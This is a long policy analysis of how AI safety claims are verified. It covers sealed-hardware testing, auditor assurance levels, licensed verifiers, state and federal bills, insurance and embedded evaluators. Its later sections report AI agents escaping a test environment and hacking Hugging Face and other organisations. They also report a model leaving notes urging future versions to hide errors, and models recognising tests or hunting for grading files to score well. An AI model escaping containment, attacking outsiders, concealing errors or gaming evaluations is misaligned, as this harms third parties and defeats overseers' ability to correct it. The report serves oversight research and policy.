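If the hardware is sound, the signed record proves that a model with a certain fingerprint got a certain score on a certain test. Such a record would have stopped Gujarat's auditors from inventing readings. It would also make $P(A \mid \text{not } T)$ very small if "tested adequately" meant only "ran this test", but the phrase usually means more than that.

A TEE will run a test correctly whether or not the test is any good. South and colleagues concede that a verified score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Of the three benchmarks in the Llama prototype, only ToxicChat has much to do with safety, but the hardware would sign an MMLU score in the same way. If the test is secret, the public sees only its fingerprint and has to trust the auditor and the regulator about its quality.

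Developers can also choose which results to publish. They could try ten tests in private and then use a TEE to repeat only the ones they passed, or repeat one test until they get a good result by chance. The compressed Llama model gave toxic responses 1.7%, 2.0% and 2.4% of the time in three set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A developer could publish only the 1.7%. To prevent this, the TEE could register every run in the public log before it starts, so that a missing result would be obvious, but private trials outside the TEE would still go unrecorded.

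Customers also need to know that the model they are using is the one that passed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a record of an AI agent's actions can have a valid signature even after someone has secretly swapped the model. Customers need a fresh fingerprint from the hardware serving them, which they often can't get. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services that sell access to models, offered this through its programming interface.

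A matching fingerprint shows only that the parts of the system it covers haven't changed. If it covers only the weights, the developer can connect the model to the internet, rewrite its standing instructions or remove a filter without changing the fingerprint. An attestation can also go out of date in three other ways that a fingerprint doesn't detect: customers find a new use for the model, attackers find a new trick, or researchers invent a better test.

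When the weights change, the fingerprint can't show whether the change matters. Rounding every weight slightly might make no practical difference, while fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove a model's safeguards, yet both produce a completely new fingerprint. A developer that updates its model weekly would have 52 fingerprints a year, and treating each as a new model would mean 52 full rounds of testing. A new fingerprint is a good reason to run a quick test, but somebody still has to decide when to repeat the thorough ones.

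### Can sealed tests answer the case against behavioural evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws increasingly rely on evidence about properties that behavioural tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and call the difference the "audit gap". In their view, SB 53 relies on evidence that would require access to a model's inner workings, while evaluators mostly see only its behaviour.

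The comparison involves a lot of judgment, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. "Demands" is also a strong word for SB 53, which calls for a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk but doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. They accept that a developer can comply without such proof, but they worry that people will treat the paperwork as proof.

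Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is about a model that behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it. How reassuring a clean record is depends on how likely a model with a hidden objective is to reveal it in each test. If that chance were 2%, the model would have an 87% chance of revealing the objective at least once in 100 independent tests, so a clean record would be quite reassuring. But nobody knows the real chance, and it could be close to zero for a model that recognises tests. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

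They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Sealed tests can largely fix the first problem, since an outsider can rerun the same test on the same model without seeing its weights. But they don't make the evidence any stronger. A signed record that a model passed 10,000 behavioural tests only shows how the model behaved in those tests, which may not be enough to support the safety claim.

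However, a TEE could also let outsiders examine a model's internal workings without being able to steal it. Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which the developer makes a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supports it with three kinds of internal evidence:

- A probe, which is a simple program that tries to read from the model's internal activity whether it has recognised a dangerous request.
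- An experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones produce the refusal.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training created the mechanism.

An independent verifier would repeat all three inside a TEE, with pass marks and a computing budget fixed in advance, and would publish the outcome even if the claim failed.

Probes have done well in some experiments. Seth and Sankarapu cite one study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. That may still not be good enough if deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them would be right only

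$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 9\%$$

of the time when it raises an alarm. A real hidden objective might also look different inside the model from the deception that researchers set up. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence could turn out to be as fragile as behavioural evidence, which is why they want three kinds that have to agree.

They think probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible today in TEEs for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They say current TEEs can't securely run models with 405 billion or more parameters without prohibitive overhead. The trial would therefore have to begin with models much smaller than those that worry regulators most. The comparison before and after training also requires access to the original model, which developers may refuse for competitive reasons.

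## January to September 2026: outside auditors, and who licenses and pays them

Sealed hardware can prove that a model got a certain score, but somebody still has to choose the tests and decide whether the results justify release. Developers increasingly ask outside assessors to help. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require some developers to hire one every year, and a bill in Congress would go further. The main disputes are over who should license the assessors and who should pay them.

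### What an outside assessor does

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that outsiders do for its members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun its tests, review its methods, or ask whether its conclusions follow from the results.
- Robustness means testing the developer's claims by different methods, which the assessor chooses. This includes trying to get past the model's safeguards.
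- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, because it did badly on questions about pathogens. An assessor who reruns the questions may find a scoring mistake, but won't learn whether they were the right questions to ask. An assessor who reviews the method may object that they test general microbiology, not the ability to make a weapon. The developer needs both checks, because a review on paper won't reveal that someone ran the test incorrectly. Even a rerun can rarely repeat the test exactly, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

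Supplementation is the weakest support for an attestation, because the assessor helps the developer test the model instead of checking the developer's claims. A developer that writes "outside experts took part in our testing" could mean any of the three.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well. They warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but readers take the finding to cover everything. They describe four ways this can happen:

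- The auditor examines the company's best-known product, while its staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions.
- The auditor tests one set-up, and the company then relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.
- A model is safe in a chat window but becomes harmful when other software strings together many of its actions.
- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the weights from the computers used for training.

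An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have made the first of these errors in July 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test environment.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how hard an auditor looked. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them:

| Level | Access | Duration | What a good result means | When feasible |
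|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Can query several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; sees a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in one system, if the company is telling the truth | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internal workings; unredacted safety cases; interviews with staff | At least several months | The company does what it claims in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
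| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Several years | Most attempts to hide something would have failed | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments beginning soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

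An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor could have missed an ability that takes more skill to bring out, or a second model the company never mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the company had followed its release procedure. That should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a well-organised deception.

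The level describes confidence in the conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues hope that stating the level will help avoid a problem familiar from financial auditing, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud and auditors think they promised much less. The labels may not help everyone, since a customer could easily take AAL-1 for the top grade.

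### Why Britain's testers would not certify a system as safe

The AI Security Institute called the science too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe, and it had several reasons for caution. Its evaluators couldn't tell how close they had come to what a determined attacker could get out of a model. They had also found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so failure in one doesn't rule out success in another. They can't safely ask a model to help cause mass casualties, so they use a harmless substitute task and have to show that it is a good one.

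More access helps with the attacker problem, because evaluators can remove safeguards and retrain the model themselves. But it doesn't show that the substitute task was a good one, so even an AAL-4 audit could rest on a poor test. The Institute still thought outside evaluations were valuable for checking companies' claims and finding weaknesses that developers could fix.

The Institute published this view in 2024. Testing has improved since then, but models have also become much more capable. Its argument allows an auditor to attest that a developer followed a stated procedure, or that certain tests found nothing, but it is a problem for any law that requires an auditor to certify the outcome itself.

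### Private checkers with a public licence

Several recent proposals do ask for that. They would have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), usually as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as keeping the risk that a model helps to cause a mass-casualty attack below an acceptable level.
2. Private organisations apply for licences, each with its own plan for measuring that outcome.
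3. A developer picks a licensed organisation and pays it.
4. If the developer passes, it gets a certificate and, in some versions, protection from certain lawsuits.
5. If the organisation certifies developers whose models don't achieve the outcome, it can lose its licence.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version that would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary version, in which developers who joined would get protection from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) when customers misuse their models. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was then a fellow, turned a version of this idea into model legislation, according to the Institute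 for Law & AI.

Supporters of IVOs think government agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies do, and that legislators can't rewrite technical rules every few months. Licensed organisations could change their tests without a new law, and competition would encourage them to find better ones. Brundage and colleagues, who also prefer private auditors under public supervision, add that this arrangement avoids giving the government all the power over AI oversight.

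People harmed by a model have less to gain from the voluntary bargain. Suppose a thief uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account. The victim may be unable to sue the developer, and the thief may have no money. Ball would require developers to meet a "heightened standard of care" to earn this protection. Potential victims are better off only if that standard prevents enough thefts to make up for the lost claims.

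Investors could find a certificate useful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 people working in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt their own firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated its ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the paper argues for certification, but the result fits the weak pledge investors made in 2023, since it is hard for investors to insist on good safety tests if they can't recognise them.

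Papakonstantinou and colleagues also think publishing more documents won't solve this. Describing a model's weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs useful information, which a developer can avoid by staying quiet. They want certifiers to look at what happens to people after a system goes into use. That evidence would stay more relevant as the system changed, but it wouldn't exist yet for a new model.

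### What the states have passed

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, though California and New York regulated such developers earlier (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also covers the auditor's access to information and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers need a framework and an audit only from 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

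Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This improves on California's SB 53, which includes no routine outside check, but a developer with a vague framework should still pass verification easily.

Connecticut made its checks voluntary. HB 5222, enacted as the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme and requires a policy institute to evaluate the results, according to the General Assembly's official analysis (2026). The Institute for Law & AI reports that certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

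According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, offered developers a shield from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's Attorney General. The Institute writes that the bill failed this session, but Gizmodo reported that the governor signed it on 9 September. Anyone planning to rely on the shield would need to check the final text.

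The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It didn't require any developer to have an audit, so enrolled auditors could have had little work.

| | Is the check compulsory? | Who chooses the checker? | Legal effect of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | The developer | The official summary mentions no protection from lawsuits |
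| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The developer, from up to five approved organisations | Helps in court, but is not a full defence |
| California SB 813, as proposed | No | The developer, from accredited organisations | Protection from tort liability |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | No | Whoever commissions the audit, from enrolled auditors | None |

If certification is voluntary, a customer can infer little from its absence. The developer may have failed, not applied because it expected to fail, or not applied for some other reason. A compulsory audit at least rules out the last two explanations.

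### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced a federal bill with a similar model in July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have different duties depending on their size over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.
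- A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department, which would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough.

The IVO would therefore check whether the company's framework is so vague that it is easy to follow, a weakness that an Illinois audit could miss. It would also examine risks from models that the company uses only internally.

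It is harder to decide what counts as good enough, because the bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of thousands of deaths, and it can't settle that by testing. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

To keep findings current, the bill would require the IVO to report at least every six months. If new information, new abilities or changes to the model led the IVO to withdraw a favourable finding between reports, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer. The IVO would have access to the company's staff and records to help it notice when a finding no longer holds.

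Customers might not find out, however, because the bill's section on verification requires a developer to publish a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days, but not of supplemental reports. If a finding proved wrong the day after a regular report, the next regular report might be six months away, and its publication another month after that. A hospital could therefore rely on the old result for about seven months after the government learned it was wrong.

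Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, 30 times California's maximum per violation.

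Officials could raise the coverage thresholds for compute and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to keep those models covered.

Congress had not passed the bill by the end of September.

### Few evaluators and few customers

The bill seems designed to allow for the possibility that there won't be enough IVOs. The duty to hire one would begin no earlier than a year after the government first licensed an IVO able to take on a client. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on the size and independence of the market.

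In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum considered few outside organisations capable of rigorous and secure assessments. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The few with more access depended on developers' goodwill for it, and sometimes for funding.

Much of the money comes from donors and governments. METR received about $17 million through a philanthropic programme in 2024. It doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded to promote auditing, had raised about $7.5 million by January 2026. Britain's government started its own testing team in 2023 with £100 million.

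Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford this. A company that only just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would have spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million audit would add

$$\frac{5}{3{,}300} \approx 0.15\%.$$

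The shortage of qualified people that companies will trust with their secrets is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

The small number of customers is also a problem. If eight frontier companies divided their work equally among four IVOs, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. Brundage and colleagues blame a similar dependence on a few large clients for failures such as Enron's, where the auditors approved misleading accounts.

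### Would a paid verifier fail its client?

Scholl thinks competition would make IVOs worse. A developer wants a quick, cheap pass, so an IVO that checks for more than the law requires would lose business to one that doesn't, much as strict credit rating agencies did.

He also doubts that the government would punish a bad IVO severely. The accountants who worked for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. An official with only four IVOs to choose from might be just as reluctant to revoke a licence.

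A rough calculation shows how much depends on catching bad IVOs early. The figures are invented. Suppose an IVO makes a profit of $2 million a year from a client that would leave if it were strict. Being lenient has a 1% chance each year of leading to a disaster that costs the IVO its licence, which is worth $20 million in future profits. The expected cost of leniency is

$$0.01 \times \$20 \text{ million} = \$200{,}000$$

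a year, only a tenth of the profit. If officials regularly repeated the IVO's tests and had a 15% chance each year of exposing it, the expected cost would rise to $3 million, and leniency would no longer pay. The FRONTIER Act would allow these repeat assessments but doesn't require any particular number of them.

The bill would also have an IVO send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then couldn't hide a bad report, or collect several opinions in private and show only the best, but it could still start with an IVO known to be lenient.

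The threat of losing its licence might also lead an IVO to recommend too many fixes. Under the bill, an IVO whose client's model proved unsafe could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious IVO might recommend dozens of fixes to protect itself, and developers could overlook the important ones.

The bill would protect an IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. By contrast, an auditor named in a share prospectus can be liable for carelessness. Some protection is understandable, because one disaster could otherwise bankrupt an IVO and few organisations might want the work. But under the bill, the main risk to an IVO would be losing its licence.

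Someone other than the developer could choose the IVO at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to encourage better tests. But IVOs could still compete for accuracy bonuses, as Gujarat's auditors did even though they couldn't compete for clients. The harder problem is deciding which AI evaluator was most accurate, because there is often no reliable second measurement to compare with the first.

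Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written before the FRONTIER Act, partly answers these worries. Fathom wants licensed evaluators, bound by conflict-of-interest rules, to test models with their own tools instead of just reading the company's paperwork. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms. Fathom also accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification, which concedes much of Scholl's argument as it applies to catastrophic risks.

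The developers also disagree with one another. According to Fathom, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal includes pooled funding for evaluators and protections against shopping for lenient ones, and would let the government block a release if outside assessment found unacceptable risk. OpenAI would have developers hire their own auditors and give the government only an advisory role. Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, so Anthropic's willingness to accept a government veto is more informative than a general statement of support for outside testing.

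Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules on auditors as the stakes rise. At AAL-2, auditors would disclose their contract terms, avoid depending on one client, and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes a body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. These protections are sensible, but they apply in full only at levels that hardly anyone has reached.

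### Making the checker pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI shares Scholl's worry but proposes a different remedy. It would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by getting it wrong. The association that German entrepreneurs founded after the 1865 boiler explosion had the same incentive.

For comparison with the IVO in the earlier example, suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and faces a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. It would expect to pay $10 million a year. A stricter test that halved the risk would save it $5 million a year, so the insurer could afford a thorough assessment and would want it to be honest.

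Insurers have acted as private regulators before. The Institute for Law & AI notes that they want to reduce risks so they can offer cheaper policies and limit their losses, and that car insurers have used safety training and devices that monitor driving. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the older example of Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Trout and Dattani work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

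CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains why relying on insurers to check AI safety may not work soon. Insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never found a good way to verify customers' security. They charged risky customers more but did little to make them safer. Nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes either, so insurers can't learn from past claims as they do with common events like fires and car crashes.

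The size of a policy also limits the insurer's incentive. If a disaster caused $100 billion of harm, an insurer with a $1 billion limit would pay for only the first 1% of it. Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover the most extreme losses and charge developers according to the risk they create. The scheme would be compulsory for developers of models above a training threshold. He concedes that it couldn't deal with human extinction, since no government would be left to pay.

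Insurance would also work poorly alongside the legal protection in some IVO proposals. Insurers pay when their customers are liable, so if certification shields a developer from lawsuits, its insurer would face fewer claims and have less reason to demand good tests. A legislature that wanted both would have to leave developers with enough liability that insurers still had a reason to demand good tests.

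Even so, insurers could help make evaluators more independent by hiring them, because an insurer loses money if a dangerous model passes. Brundage and colleagues mention a draft standard from the AI Underwriting Company under which businesses could get better terms by choosing audited models. They also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary policies, because companies that don't know whether they have cover can't easily respond to its price.

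### A private regulator with a federal agency behind it

Some companies and legislators want an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that, under SEC supervision, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that FINRA's history gives little reason to expect such a regulator to be fast and independent.

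When Congress set up this kind of self-regulation in the 1930s, the SEC was supposed to have a secondary role. The private bodies didn't always do their job well, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change their rules. The private bodies survived, but with far less freedom. An AI version could lose its freedom in the same way, and would then be as slow as the agencies it was meant to replace.

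The Constitution also generally bars Congress from letting private parties use government power over others without real public supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. A private body's refusal to certify a model seems similar to an expulsion if the developer needs the certificate to release the model.

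The Cato Institute would therefore let private bodies do research, set technical standards and run tests, while a government agency would make or quickly review any decision to punish a company or block a release. The FRONTIER Act already follows some of this advice, since an IVO could report a dangerous model but only the Commerce Secretary could suspend it.

The Cato Institute would also split the work among specialised bodies. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the health department. A central office would set minimum standards so that developers couldn't seek out the most lenient body.

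Specialists may well design better tests, but dividing the work among them risks the abstraction errors that worry Brundage and colleagues. Each body could correctly approve its own part while nobody examined how the parts work together. The certificates would also go out of date at different rates. A new hacking tool might undermine a model's cybersecurity certificate in a week without affecting its biological one, so a customer would need to check the date and conditions of each.

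## July to November 2026: incidents during testing and evaluators placed inside companies

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR believed the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

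The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An executive unaware of the warning signs could therefore have honestly signed a false statement on 15 July that the company's tests had harmed no outsiders.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. ITPro reports that later admissions included the hacking of an Australian government website. It also reports that misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI systems.

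Some of the bad behaviour began earlier, in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had started leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

### Why a check at release comes too late

A certificate required only at release would not have protected Hugging Face. METR had warned about this gap in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but an advanced model can endanger outsiders while still in the laboratory. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals its developers never intended. Withdrawing the model from the public doesn't end the risk of theft, since the developer still has the weights.

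METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, which can still prevent a lot of misuse by customers. It also wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a model widely, to forecast those abilities before training, and to monitor and secure models that the public can't see.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, made a newer version of the argument on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often seen only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Testing that version can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so Apollo concludes that a final test could not have caught it.

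An outside evaluator placed at OpenAI might not have caught the attack, though Apollo is right about the timing. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider and took a week to work out what had happened. An evaluator would have had a better chance before the attack, by noticing that the test environment was too easy to escape. Apollo also hoped to do this kind of work, so it stood to benefit from its conclusion.

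The timing matters to investors too, because a company can face claims over a test of a model it never releases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, is partly about how it ran its tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is another reason to look beyond the final test. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, gave figures for it in a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. According to the summary of the talk (Hobbhahn, 2025), awareness was about 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some models searched the test environment for the file containing the grading program. The two figures come from different models, so they don't show a growth rate.

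How much could this distort a safety test? Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate $r$ the rest of the time. The test will show a rate of

$$(1-a)\,r.$$

If $r$ is 10% and $a$ is 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%, a modest error. If $a$ is 95%, the measured rate is only 0.5%. The true value of $a$ could be much higher than the measured one, because evaluators often look for awareness in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and may miss awareness it doesn't write down.

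There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models might simply have become better at recognising tests.

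The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and rarer when they added such thoughts. So part of the thirtyfold improvement may come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested, though these results don't show how much.

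Experts disagree about how bad the problem has become. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026 that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, is more optimistic. He told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is pretty strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve a long-term goal.

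Someone inside the company can partly overcome evaluation awareness by reading records of training and everyday internal work, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. They can also question earlier versions of the model. The public can't see most of this material, but Apollo Research points out that an outsider could examine it and publish only the conclusion.

### Pledges, conditions and an accord

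On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period, with access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same day and promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

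Six days later more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. AI companies can't own them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
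- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can request redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that doesn't dry up after an unflattering report.
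- Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is sensible if the problem is a security hole, because early publication would help attackers. But the delay also means that readers learn about a system that has changed since the assessor examined it.

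On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to the text quoted by NPR. The accord is voluntary, like the White House promises of 2023.

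The word "or" lets companies choose what kind of assessment they get. An auditor might only check that a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator might try to make the model misbehave. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The objection is a good one, although her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter definitions.

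Desai also describes a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company. The service includes new technical tests every quarter, so its findings are less likely to become outdated.

### What the four assessors will do at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

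| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions, including training records, relevant code and intermediate versions |
| METR | Look for harmful behaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records |
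| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's tests after training detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety cases |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will send six people for four months, or about 500 person-days if they all work full-time. By comparison, three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

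The assessment covers four claims, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that any developer must be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer's control.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. The model never tried it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, the developer would notice.

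The claim about internal use is especially hard to establish because it includes the word "never". If Apollo checked $n$ randomly chosen records and found nothing, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no attempts in a sample of 30,000 records would thus still allow a rate of one in 10,000, which could mean 100 attempts in a company with a million such records. Apollo can do better than random sampling by starting with records that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, provided that the monitors work. Whether they work depends on the claim about noticing suspicious reasoning, so if that claim failed, the evidence for the other claims would be weaker too.

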